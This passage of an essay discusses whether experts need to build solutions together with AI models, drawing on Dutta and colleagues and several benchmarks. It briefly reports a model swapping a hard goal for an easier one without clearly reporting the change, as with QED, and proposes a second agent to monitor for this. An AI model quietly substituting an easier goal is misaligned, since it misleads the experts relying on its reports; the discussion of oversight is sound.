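This work does little to make anyone more certain that the result is true, but it helps other people use the ideas and decide what to try next. Models may take over much of it too, since they can practise explaining arguments.

Programmers seldom have a check as strong as a Lean proof. They can test whether software does what they specified, but a test of the nurse schedule will catch an early shift after a late one only if somebody thought to include a rule against it.

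### Whether experts have to build the solution with the model

In *Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation*, Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) argue that complex problems in expert fields call for "co-construction", in which a person and a model build the solution together, step by step. People often don't know exactly what they want until they have seen some attempts, so the two have to work out the goal as they go. The expert may also know things the model doesn't, such as what the people affected need, while the model can search more material and run more tests than the expert can.

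The argument also relies on models being too weak to do such work alone, which has become less convincing. The main example is a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, which ignored instructions to write a complete program and broke one feature while changing another. GPT-6 Astra has since completed most of the software projects in *SWE-Clar* without a person building any of them. Dutta and colleagues say that cooperation between people would be a less sensible template if AI could solve complex expert problems alone.

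Others expect people's share of the work to shrink to setting goals and checking results. *QED* is already close to this, since a person supplies only the problem statement and the system does the rest. The spanning tree paper also supports this view, because its authors mainly verified and explained what the model had found.

These successes in mathematics don't refute Dutta and colleagues, who explicitly exclude problems with a complete specification that a computer can check, such as winning at chess. Many famous open problems in mathematics now fit that description. Their argument is strongest where the specification is incomplete. In *SWE-Clar*, the weaker models failed nearly every project unless they could question the client.

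Even there, the client only answered questions and did none of the building. The programming evidence therefore supports discussing the goal with the model more clearly than working as equal partners throughout. Equal partnership did well in *HAS-BENCH*, but mostly because it let the agent get information and approval. *CentaurEval* is better evidence that a person can improve the method itself, but it used models available in July 2025. Luo and colleagues warn that whether a task needs a person depends on the model, so newer agents may solve some of their tasks alone.

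Findings about what people add go out of date at different rates, depending on why the model needed help. If it couldn't find a good algorithm, the finding may be out of date within months. If the person knew something that wasn't written down, the finding should last longer, although a model that asks better questions would need less of that person's time.

Dutta and colleagues also give a reason for co-construction that doesn't depend on how able the models are. Someone who takes part from the start can correct a wrong assumption before the model builds on it, and will understand the result better. They recognise that a model allowed to help define the goal may replace a hard goal with an easier one, as happened with *QED*. They suggest using a second, independent agent to alert the expert to any change the first one hasn't clearly reported.

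Staying involved takes time, and reviewing a model's work can be slower and duller than doing it. But someone still has to answer for the outcome, whether by signing a paper, treating a patient or approving a change to a booking. If the programmer approves the nurse schedule without checking it, the hospital can hold someone responsible for an unstaffed ward, but the approval does nothing to prevent one. Since the model writes most of the code, the programmer could spend an afternoon going through the shift rules with the nurses.
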